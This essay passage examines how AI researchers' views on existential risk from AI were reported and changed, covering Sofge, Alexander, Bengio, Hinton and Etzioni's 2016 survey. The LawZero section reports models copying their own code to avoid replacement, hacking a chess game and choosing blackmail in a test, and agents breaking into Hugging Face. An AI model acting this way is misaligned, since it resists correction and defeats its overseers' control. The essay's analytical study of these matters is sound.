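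### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

Sofge stated the consensus claim most plainly in the second article, where he wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers, people who grapple with making systems that work at all", are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future". Two weeks earlier he had written in the same magazine that some people within the AI community were extremely concerned. The word "genuine" reconciles the two statements only by implying that those people did not count.

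He also wrote that only a science fiction writer, or someone who isn't a computer scientist, could imagine the puzzle of general intelligence suddenly solving itself. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing and helped build some of the first computers, described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

Four people are a very small sample. Suppose Sofge had picked four researchers at random from the whole field. The chance that none of them was worried would be about 6 percent if half the field were worried (0.5⁴), and about 24 percent if 30 percent were (0.7⁴). Four calm answers would therefore be decent evidence against the claim that most researchers were worried, but weak evidence against the claim that nearly a third were.

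His four researchers were also less independent of one another than a random sample would be. Two ran the same company, Vicarious, and LeCun and Bengio had worked together since the 1990s. Mark Zuckerberg, LeCun's employer, also invested in Vicarious, according to Wikipedia's article *D. Scott Phoenix*.

Sofge could reasonably defend asking only people who worked on learning systems, since deep learning was behind most of the recent progress and they knew its limits best. They were therefore well placed to judge the path claim. He might have done better to ask reinforcement learning researchers about the goals claim, because their programs, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward, regularly find ways to earn it that nobody intended.

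AI researchers also had something to lose from public alarm, as Bengio's remark about investors and students shows. This information would have been useful to readers, though it doesn't mean any of the researchers was insincere.

Sofge was probably right about the general mood. Katja Grace, who studied forecasts of AI, later read survey comments from machine learning researchers about where people with her concerns went wrong. Grace (2017) summed up a common view among them, which was that existing systems could handle only well-specified problems and that an AI that could live a successful life even as a rat seemed "wildly ambitious". This was similar to the mouse comparison made in 2015. But many of the comments were about how far off human-level AI was, and a researcher can think it is very far off and still want someone to study the danger. In the New York Times, Markoff (2016) wrote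 that "a vast majority" of AI researchers had treated the idea of runaway superintelligence more sceptically than Hawking, Musk and Gates had. That may well have been true, but it does not show how many of the sceptics thought safety research was a waste of time.

### Scott Alexander's counter-list

By May the same quotations were circulating again. On Marginal Revolution the writer Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought of the risks. He quoted Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman of Brown University, LeCun and Ng, taking LeCun's words from Sofge's article and Ng's from the Fusion interview. Because much of the evidence was repeated, someone who had read all three articles might have thought there was more of it than there was.

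Alexander complained that Naam had quoted "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers as all the other stories" and had not mentioned that others disagreed. He then drew up a list of his own. To qualify, a person had to be an eminent professor or a respected scientist in industry, had to work in AI and machine learning, and had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is the point at which machines outthink people and begin to improve themselves.)

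Ten of the twelve people named were living researchers. Russell had warned of "species-ending problems" if machines more capable than people had the wrong values. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, foresaw an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued, and said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". David McAllester thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, but expected its early stages to be safe enough to use as a test bed.

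These people were clearly AI researchers, so Sofge's sentence in the second article was wrong. But Alexander's list has many of the faults he found in the articles. He chose the names for their opinions, which Sofge at least said he had not done, and he thanked people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risk, for their help. Legg, Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who is also on the list, had all worked at the same small institute in Switzerland.

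Because his criteria used "and/or", they also included people who expected superintelligence without fearing it, such as Hans Moravec, a roboticist who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Turing and Good had died before 2015, so neither could assess that year's systems.

A list like this can show only the minimum number of eminent researchers who held such views. If 200 people in the world were eminent enough to qualify, to take an invented number, ten names would show that at least 5 percent of them held such views, but the true share could be 50 percent. Alexander's list therefore does not refute Sofge's earlier description, "in the extreme minority", although Sofge had offered no evidence for it.

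One of Alexander's readers objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that nobody should dismiss worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant, because doing both leaves no one to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then the researchers who aren't worried need the same scrutiny, and none of this helps establish whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

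Alexander also quoted Russell's claim that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think that the field should take the issue very seriously. In an August 2026 interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gates similarly said that the people who best understood AI were "very worried" in private. Both men may have accurately reported what they heard, but people tend to confide in those they expect to agree with them.

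### Where the two sides agreed

Alexander worried that readers would take his list as proof of a major controversy. He wrote that the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. He agreed with both and thought the leading people warning about AI risk did too. Those giving the warnings did not generally expect human-level AI sooner than the sceptics did. Bostrom's own predicted dates were later than those of the researchers he had surveyed with Vincent Müller.

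According to Alexander, sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic. Two days later, Krakovna (2015) welcomed his account in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which had good reason to want a united field.

Independent evidence supports it. All four of Sofge's researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, as did Russell, Legg and three others on Alexander's list. Sofge had ended his second article by admitting that the scientists were at least "pondering" superintelligence, and that "the difference between panic and caution is a matter of degree". Alexander would have had much less to answer if Sofge had begun with that admission.

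Some researchers didn't belong in either camp. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the field's main professional association, mocked the idea that researchers were piling up "Smartonium" that would explode once enough of it was in one place. But Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, also discussed how to prevent one. He thought it could happen only if people built a system designed for it.

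But in 2015 the agreement required only a small research budget, which people who put the danger at one in ten and people who put it at one in ten thousand could both support. They would disagree once someone proposed slowing AI down, or once advanced AI arrived sooner than expected. Alexander himself saw a serious disagreement over whether a sudden takeoff would leave any time to react, and suspected that most researchers with opinions had not understood that possibility.

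In 2015, LeCun cited Bengio as his authority for saying that there was plenty of time. Bengio later criticized LeCun for claiming that AI would not wipe out humanity, saying "he doesn't know — nobody knows" in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023).

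## Yoshua Bengio's 2016 interview and his later change of view

Bengio still thought there was plenty of time when he gave MIT Technology Review an interview in January 2016. The magazine presented it as an insider's reply to Musk and Hawking. Seven years later he was warning that AI might end humanity, and so was Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

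### The interview

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) began by asking Bengio whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing. Bengio answered that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress. He said the impressive results came from many years of small steps, including "mundane things like more data and computer power", and that people underestimated how much more science the field needed.

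Asked whether researchers could accidentally release Musk's demon, Bengio replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said journalists liked the story of someone in a garage with an amazing idea, and companies liked to announce that AI was almost here and that they would deliver it. When Knight asked whether AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control, Bengio said, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said a machine learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only in very specialized ways.

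That accurately described the methods of 2016. But Bostrom and Hawking were worried about later machines, which a statement about "these days" does not cover. By 2026, AI systems were doing part of AI research, though people still directed it.

Bengio called unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled examples, a big unsolved problem. He said that people had to mark the pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of driving images, and that because humans and animals don't learn that way, "we're missing something big". He also thought researchers would have to combine deep learning with reasoning and logic.

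He was right about what was missing, since large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text. They also use attention, which lets a network pick out the parts of its input that matter at each step. Attention came partly from Bengio's own laboratory in 2014, so this important component already existed when he gave the interview, though he did not know how far it would lead. The "mundane" ingredients also did more than he expected. In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that GPT-4 probably owed its advances to more computing power, longer training and better data, with no fundamental change in design.

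Knight remarked that it must be odd to have to explain that AI wasn't about to take over the world. Bengio said that machines were "still so stupid" and that people were frightened because they connected the new demonstrations with science fiction. Knight ended by asking whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences. "Absolutely", Bengio answered. "We ought to be talking about these things." For the foreseeable future, though, he worried less about computers taking over than about military uses, manipulative advertising and people losing their jobs.

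The magazine said in its subheading that people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines "are misunderstanding the state of computer science". Bengio's first answers support this criticism of anyone who thought such machines were close, but his "Absolutely" shows that he did not think the whole subject was a misunderstanding. He made the timing claim and a mild form of the path claim. He did not make the goals claim, since none of his answers denied that a very capable machine might be hard to control.

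In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, the person who posted it grouped Bengio with Ng and LeCun as sceptics about imminent extinction. Another reader replied that Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people working on long-term safety. A doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, who had spoken to him about the subject several times, wrote that "he has moved on this issue".

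Bengio is a poor example of a researcher who dismissed existential risk. He complained about fear-mongering in 2015 but also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter that year. He doubted that machines would take over any time soon, but he never said that studying the possibility was a waste of effort.

### A machine that reads a paragraph

Bengio also told Knight that a machine would count as understanding language if people could give it a paragraph, "ask any question about it", and get reasonable answers, as they would from a human. He thought the field was "still far from that".

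Five months later, researchers at Stanford released a limited version of this test. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset contained more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and a program could answer each by copying words from the passage. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba slightly exceeded the human score on one of its two measures. The programs had not passed Bengio's test, because a program could often find the right words without understanding much. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages in 2017, the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 percent.

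To answer "any question", a machine must also say why a character might have lied, or what would have happened if she hadn't. ChatGPT came close to this in November 2022, and GPT-4 could do it for ordinary paragraphs in March 2023, about seven years after the interview. Bengio wrote that within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, he began to realize that the best systems had mostly achieved "mastery of language".

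Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then judged which was the person. When the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants chose it 73 percent of the time. The experiment tests imitation more than reading, but a program that could not follow a paragraph would have done badly.

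Language models still sometimes invent an answer when the paragraph doesn't contain one, which is a real fault but hardly leaves them "far from" the standard Bengio described. He had not offered the test as a measure of human-level AI, and he does not think that passing it shows AI has reached that level. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he says that AI systems know far more than people do but are "stupid" in other ways, like a child.

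### Why he changed his mind

In January 2017 Bengio attended a Future of Life Institute conference at Asilomar, California. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Conn (2017) asked him for the institute whether he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. "True", he said, adding that he had not really known the people who worked on it. Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspired him, but he still thought the participants had said too little about people misusing AI.

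Bengio signed the principles that came out of the meeting, with a reservation. One principle was that highly autonomous systems should have goals that could be "assured to align with human values". He found "assured" too strong because perfect alignment might be impossible, and suggested something like "we'll do our best". By 2023 his estimate of the time available had changed more than his technical opinion, and he was treating much the same problem as an emergency, writing that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

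Bengio wrote in his 2023 essay that he had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and had understood its argument that a machine might not behave as people intended. But at the time he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and probably so unlike existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Ng's best defence was the same argument. Bengio was glad that others studied safety, but he continued with his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

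When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but its successes increasingly impressed him over the following weeks. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main gap. He had spent over two years working on his own method for closing it. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, "with 90% confidence".

That range, 2028 to 2043, was narrow for someone whose previous estimate had just failed. If he divided the remaining 10 percent evenly, he was allowing only a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would take longer than 20 years. He loosened the range in July 2024, accepting in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that progress could stall and human-level AI could take decades. In the 2026 podcast, he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines".

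Bengio was also alarmed by an argument he credited to Hinton. Human speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, but computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A system that learned on the same principles as a person could therefore soon know far more than any person. This weakens Bengio's 2016 answer about self-improvement, since learning need not be slow if thousands of copies learn at once and share the results.

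His family also influenced him. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that he already knew some of the arguments about safety but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about his children and grandchild. His love for them may explain why he stopped ignoring evidence he already had, though it is not itself evidence about AI. New AI systems seem to have influenced him more than new arguments, since he had heard Russell's ideas in 2017 and read them at length by 2019 but changed his view only after ChatGPT.

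The BBC dramatized this change on 31 May 2023 with a website headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied ever saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers around doing something useful for society. Despite his denial, the podcast host was still using the word "lost" in 2026.

Critics explained the new prominence of such warnings differently. Kyunghyun Cho, who had worked under Bengio and helped develop the attention mechanism, told VentureBeat that the talk of extinction was driven by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its donors pay for research on AI risk. Cho thought Silicon Valley had too many people with a "savior complex".

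Donors concerned about existential risk later supported Bengio. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest* (Goldman, 2026) lists the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, among the backers of his non-profit. But he founded it two years after he changed his mind, so its funding cannot explain the change. Commercial interest does not explain it either, since according to Fortune (2023) he was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant.

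Bengio told Goldman that people keep out thoughts that threaten their picture of themselves, and that he had done this about his own research in the years before 2023. His explanation is believable, but the same bias could now work in the other direction. He has built an institute and a public role around the danger, which gives him reasons not to notice if it shrinks. In 2023 he conceded that biases were "most likely" still affecting him.

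### LawZero and his position in 2026

In 2016 Bengio said that deep learning needed to be combined with reasoning. In Observer's *Yoshua Bengio On A.I. Risks, Model Breakthroughs and Canada’s Role* (2025), he identified the September 2024 release of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, as the moment this happened. He said that better reasoning had also brought early signs of deception and self-preservation.

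He responded by starting LawZero, a non-profit research organisation announced on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio gave examples of the behaviour that worried him. One model, when it learned that a new version would replace it, copied its own code to where the new version would run. Another, when it was losing at chess, hacked the computer to win. Anthropic's Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, though Bengio explains in the podcast that this was a simulation and the engineer's compromising emails were fake. The blackmail result is evidence against the goals claim, but it can't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

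LawZero's proposed remedy is a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. It would treat what people write as behaviour to explain, without assuming it is true, and would estimate how probable one statement is given others. When a separate AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm. The agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough.

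The limit would have to be very low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard allows actions that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If agents take a million such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. Bengio has also acknowledged that people could misuse a safe method.

He was nevertheless hopeful at the start of 2026. He told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin", and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others who worried about catastrophe agreed. In the podcast, he said that AI could handle software tasks that take a person about half an hour, that this length was doubling every seven months, and that the trend would reach human level in about five years. At that rate, AI would by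 then handle tasks that take a person about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. He warned that progress might speed up or slow down.

He sounded more pessimistic as the year went on. In February, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had evidence behind them (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" of what might happen. The day after he spoke, Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million.

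By late 2026 Bengio wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier", he told the broadcaster. In an article on his website, he urges employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they put safety first. This is consistent with his optimism in January, because he can think that a safe design is possible and still doubt that companies will wait for it. He also still worries about misuse, and warns that AI could manipulate voters or concentrate power.

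### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was gloomier than Bengio from the start. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes a conversation he had with Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he did not expect AI to arrive for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and he thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

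The reporter then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. It can happen with a baby and its mother, he said, because of "biological hardwiring", but less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton thus made a strong timing claim and, in the same conversation, came close to Bostrom's view of control. When MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) listed respected AI researchers to show that the worry was not confined to cranks, it included him. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

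Hinton left Google in spring 2023. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. At Cambridge, he said he had decided "to shout fire" without knowing what to do about it or which way to run (New Statesman, 2023). By November he was explaining the danger in Bostrom's terms. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports him saying that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and that nobody knows how to stop machines from wanting it.

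Some of his later remarks went further than his reasons justified. Galchen heard him lecture to students in January 2024 and found him cheerful and "apparently certain" that everything would soon go terribly wrong. That is her impression of a talk full of jokes, but the lack of a solution so far would not justify certainty. In August 2025 he returned to the example of the baby and its mother, this time as a source of hope, and proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

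### What a reversal is worth

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control something smarter than themselves, and Bengio already doubted in 2017 that anyone could align such a system perfectly. Their reversals are therefore better evidence that AI progressed faster than leading experts expected than evidence that advanced AI will escape control.

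The two researchers' changes of view also damaged the consensus claim, because neither could be dismissed as an outsider who did not understand neural networks. A reader who found Bengio's authority reassuring in 2016 needs a reason to discount it now. But anyone who cites his later warnings has to accept that he once badly misjudged the pace of progress and may have overcorrected.

An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much weight to put on such reversals. Suppose a leading researcher has a 30 percent chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is serious and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was serious should raise that to about 18 percent after one reversal, and to about 31 percent after two independent ones. But LeCun and Ng saw the same systems and did not become alarmed, even though Ng wrote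 in *Existential Risk?* that he really respected Bengio and Hinton. Counting those two as well lowers the 31 percent to about 23 percent.

The two reversals were also not independent. Bengio and Hinton had been colleagues for decades, and ChatGPT and its successor alarmed both of them. In May 2023 Bengio said that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, according to Claims Journal (2023). Counting the two reversals as one lowers the figure to about 13 percent. News coverage can make reversals seem more common than they are, because it usually doesn't report on scientists who keep the same view.

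Readers can also examine the arguments directly. MIRI wrote that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that a speaker's standing matters much less once people have heard the reasons. MIRI was defending people who looked like cranks, but the principle applies equally to Turing Award winners. Bengio did not always follow it. In 2024 he supported his case by noting that the three most cited AI experts, of whom he was the most cited, were now worried.

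Cho objected to this use of famous names. He said that science advances through the work of thousands of people, and that the forecasts of individual "hero scientists" have a large subjective element. He declined to publicize his own forecast because "my authority is not well-calibrated". Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer design behind modern language models, was blunter. In Fortune (2023), he called the fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and said that they relied on extraordinary leaps of imagination. Gomez ran an AI company, but Hinton had invested in it, so financial interests don't fully explain their disagreement.

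Other critics say that the two men draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* repeats the journalist Alex Reisner's complaint that Bengio spoke about future deception by AI without mentioning how fake videos already affected public debate. The complaint may be fair about the speech Reisner heard, but not about Bengio's work as a whole, since the international safety report he chairs covers deepfakes and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

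The harder objection is that nobody has shown how the catastrophe would happen. An essay in Noema considers what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat, and argues that the unknowns grow too fast for distant forecasts to be a practical basis for planning. Bengio, however, says that when the stakes are this high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about, and that nobody can yet demonstrate a method for controlling such a machine. He adds that laws and treaties may take decades to establish.

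The side that should carry that burden depends partly on the precaution's drawbacks. Bengio's argument easily justifies a research budget like the one he supported in 2015. The halt he wanted by late 2026 would delay medical and scientific benefits that he also values, so justifying it requires a better estimate of the danger than two famous changes of mind can provide.

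## Oren Etzioni's survey and the reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell

Sofge had questioned four researchers and Alexander had listed ten, too few to show how common worry about superintelligence was among people who build AI. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI surveyed a larger group. He reported the answers that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Six weeks later, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had taken part in the survey, objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat.

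### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni had opposed the warnings since December 2014, when he answered Musk and Hawking in an essay for Backchannel. He thought the popular fear of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". In a passage that a blog reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he wrote that people assume a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will". *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes him as saying that the claim that AI will start doing what it wants is like the claim that a calculator will start making its own calculations.

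In a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni called AlphaGo, Google's Go program, a "fancy calculator" that "doesn't even know it won". In his view, people confuse intelligence with autonomy because they are used to human intelligence, and humans have both.

Etzioni was right that a machine can be intelligent without being autonomous. A Go program chooses strong moves but makes no plans between games. But his argument works only against machines that invent their own goals, which Bostrom's machines don't do. Bostrom's machine that puts electrodes into people's faces, for example, is carrying out an instruction. A reader made this objection in *Etzioni*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, writing that "the will we give it is perfectly adequate to screw us over".

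Another reader argued that autonomy is easy to add. Suppose a program only answers questions about what to do next to reach a goal. Someone can write a short loop that carries out each answer, feeds the result back to the program and queries it again. Together they will act without supervision until they reach the goal. Engineers later built agents from language models in much this way, because customers would pay for software that finishes a job. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy was correct, but it gave little reassurance once companies had a reason to combine the two.

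Etzioni also knew from his own research that a program can do damage by following instructions. In 1994 he and his colleague Daniel Weld published *The First Law of Robotics*, about software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In one of their examples, an agent asked to free up disk space deletes files its owner cannot replace. They proposed ways to tell an agent which things it must leave alone and which it must restore afterwards. The agent in the example has no will of its own, and it has the same fault as Bostrom's smile machine on a much smaller scale.

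Etzioni also wrote in the 2014 essay that AI programs could not pass a fourth-grade science test, and that much of what is easy for a child would stay extremely difficult for AI "for many years to come". His institute then offered $50,000 for a program that could take an eighth-grade science test. In an October 2016 interview in Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that more than 780 teams had worked on it for several months and none had scored above 60 percent, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. In 2019, the institute's own program, Aristo, scored over 90 percent on questions of this kind, excluding those with diagrams. It relied heavily on language models trained on unlabelled text. Such a test measures much less than a child's understanding, but Etzioni had chosen it as a realistic measure of the state of AI.

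### One question for 193 Fellows

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional association, elects Fellows for significant work in AI, usually over at least ten years. In March 2016 it sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows, or 41 percent, answered.

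| Answer | Share of answers | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

None of the Fellows chose the next ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without a machine that fits the definition of superintelligence. Seventy-four Fellows answered "more than 25 years" or "never", which is good evidence that senior researchers did not think superintelligence was close.

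The article's subtitle went further than the survey, saying that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. Etzioni reached this claim by describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treating a danger beyond that horizon as no danger. The Fellows he surveyed had not agreed to either step. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it.

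Russell was one of the best-known researchers worried about AI risk, but because he had answered "more than 25 years", Etzioni's article counted him as evidence that researchers weren't worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The 20 Fellows who answered "never" come closest to supporting the headline, because a superintelligence that is never built can't threaten anyone. But they were a quarter of those who replied, and some of them may have worried about weaker machines.

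Dafoe and Russell proposed an opposite headline, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", which they thought the answers supported equally well. The arithmetic is right, since 60 of the 80 gave some date, but "inevitable" is too strong. The question asked when superintelligence would arrive, and the only recorded answers were a date or "never", so a Fellow who thought it likely but not certain had to choose a date. A fair headline would have been that three quarters of the Fellows expected superintelligence one day and hardly any expected it within 25 years. Dafoe and Russell's version still shows, as they intended, how easily the numbers could support an opposite story.

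A month after the article, Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked the Fellows when there would be a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense", and used their answers to explain why he put human-level AI at least 25 years away. He had actually asked about superintelligence. Human-level AI could arrive long before that, so the survey did not measure when the Fellows expected it. He then asked whether readers would trust "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood", although Russell was himself an AI researcher.

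The headlines of both articles changed. Etzioni's University of Washington page lists his article as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts found it in November 2019 under the title "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". This is milder, but the survey did not collect opinions about a threat. AI Impacts recorded the reply as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", but the other version of the headline has "we" instead of "the Experts". "We" is the better word, because two people wrote the article and the surveys do not show that the experts in general shared their worry.

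### The survey in Bostrom's book

Etzioni had complained that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys. Bostrom had run the most important one with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes it in full.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They coined the term because they feared that familiar terms like "singularity" would put some people off. They asked each person for the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. They then asked people to assume that the machine would exist and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity,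 from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The questionnaire went to four groups: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI; people who had attended conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-like ability); members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. In the table, the dates are medians and the percentages for bad outcomes are averages.

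| Group | Answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
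| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

On average, the most-cited authors put the probability of a good outcome at 60 percent and of a bad one at 21 percent. They were more hopeful than fearful, but they gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, so it is hard to say they saw no threat.

The chapter also cites AI researcher Donald Michie's poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the others called it "substantial".

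### Checking the reply against the numbers

Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with this survey, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who responded to it put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity at 15 percent or more.

The surveys do agree on dates. Someone whose answers matched the medians of the most-cited authors would give human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches about 36 percent by 2041. Superintelligence would presumably come later, so its chance by 2041 must be lower. In March 2016 the same person would therefore have ticked "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did. But few people would describe something with a one-in-three chance as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Etzioni's survey could not detect this uncertainty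 because it asked for a single answer.

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that more than half of Bostrom's respondents put the 50 percent date more than 25 years away. That fits the medians counting from 2012 or 2013, when the respondents answered. From 2016, the overall median of 2040 is only 24 years away, though the median for the most-cited authors is still more than 25.

"Entirely consistent" is too strong because the surveys differed in how many people answered "never". A quarter of the Fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive, while only 4 percent in the earlier survey said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 percent. The difference in the questions may explain much of this, since the earlier survey asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than outthinking the best minds in practically every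 field. The most-cited authors also gave superintelligence a median chance of only 50 percent within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, so many of them may have thought it might never come. The results are compatible, but they don't show that the two groups held the same view.

The chapter gives only averages for the outcomes, so readers cannot use it to confirm the claim about 15 percent. An average of 21 percent could mean that most people answered about 20 percent, or that a few answered 90 percent and the rest close to zero. If all 29 authors answered, the average shows only that at least three of them, not more than half, gave 15 percent or more. With just two such answers, even if both were 100 percent, the average would be below 21 if everyone else answered 14 percent or less.

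Even so, the claim may well be correct. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the anonymous individual answers on a website, so Dafoe and Russell could have counted them directly. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, also mentions a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell. The results page of PT-AI, the website of the philosophy and theory conferences, now refers readers to the chapter and does not show the individual answers.

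### Who answered

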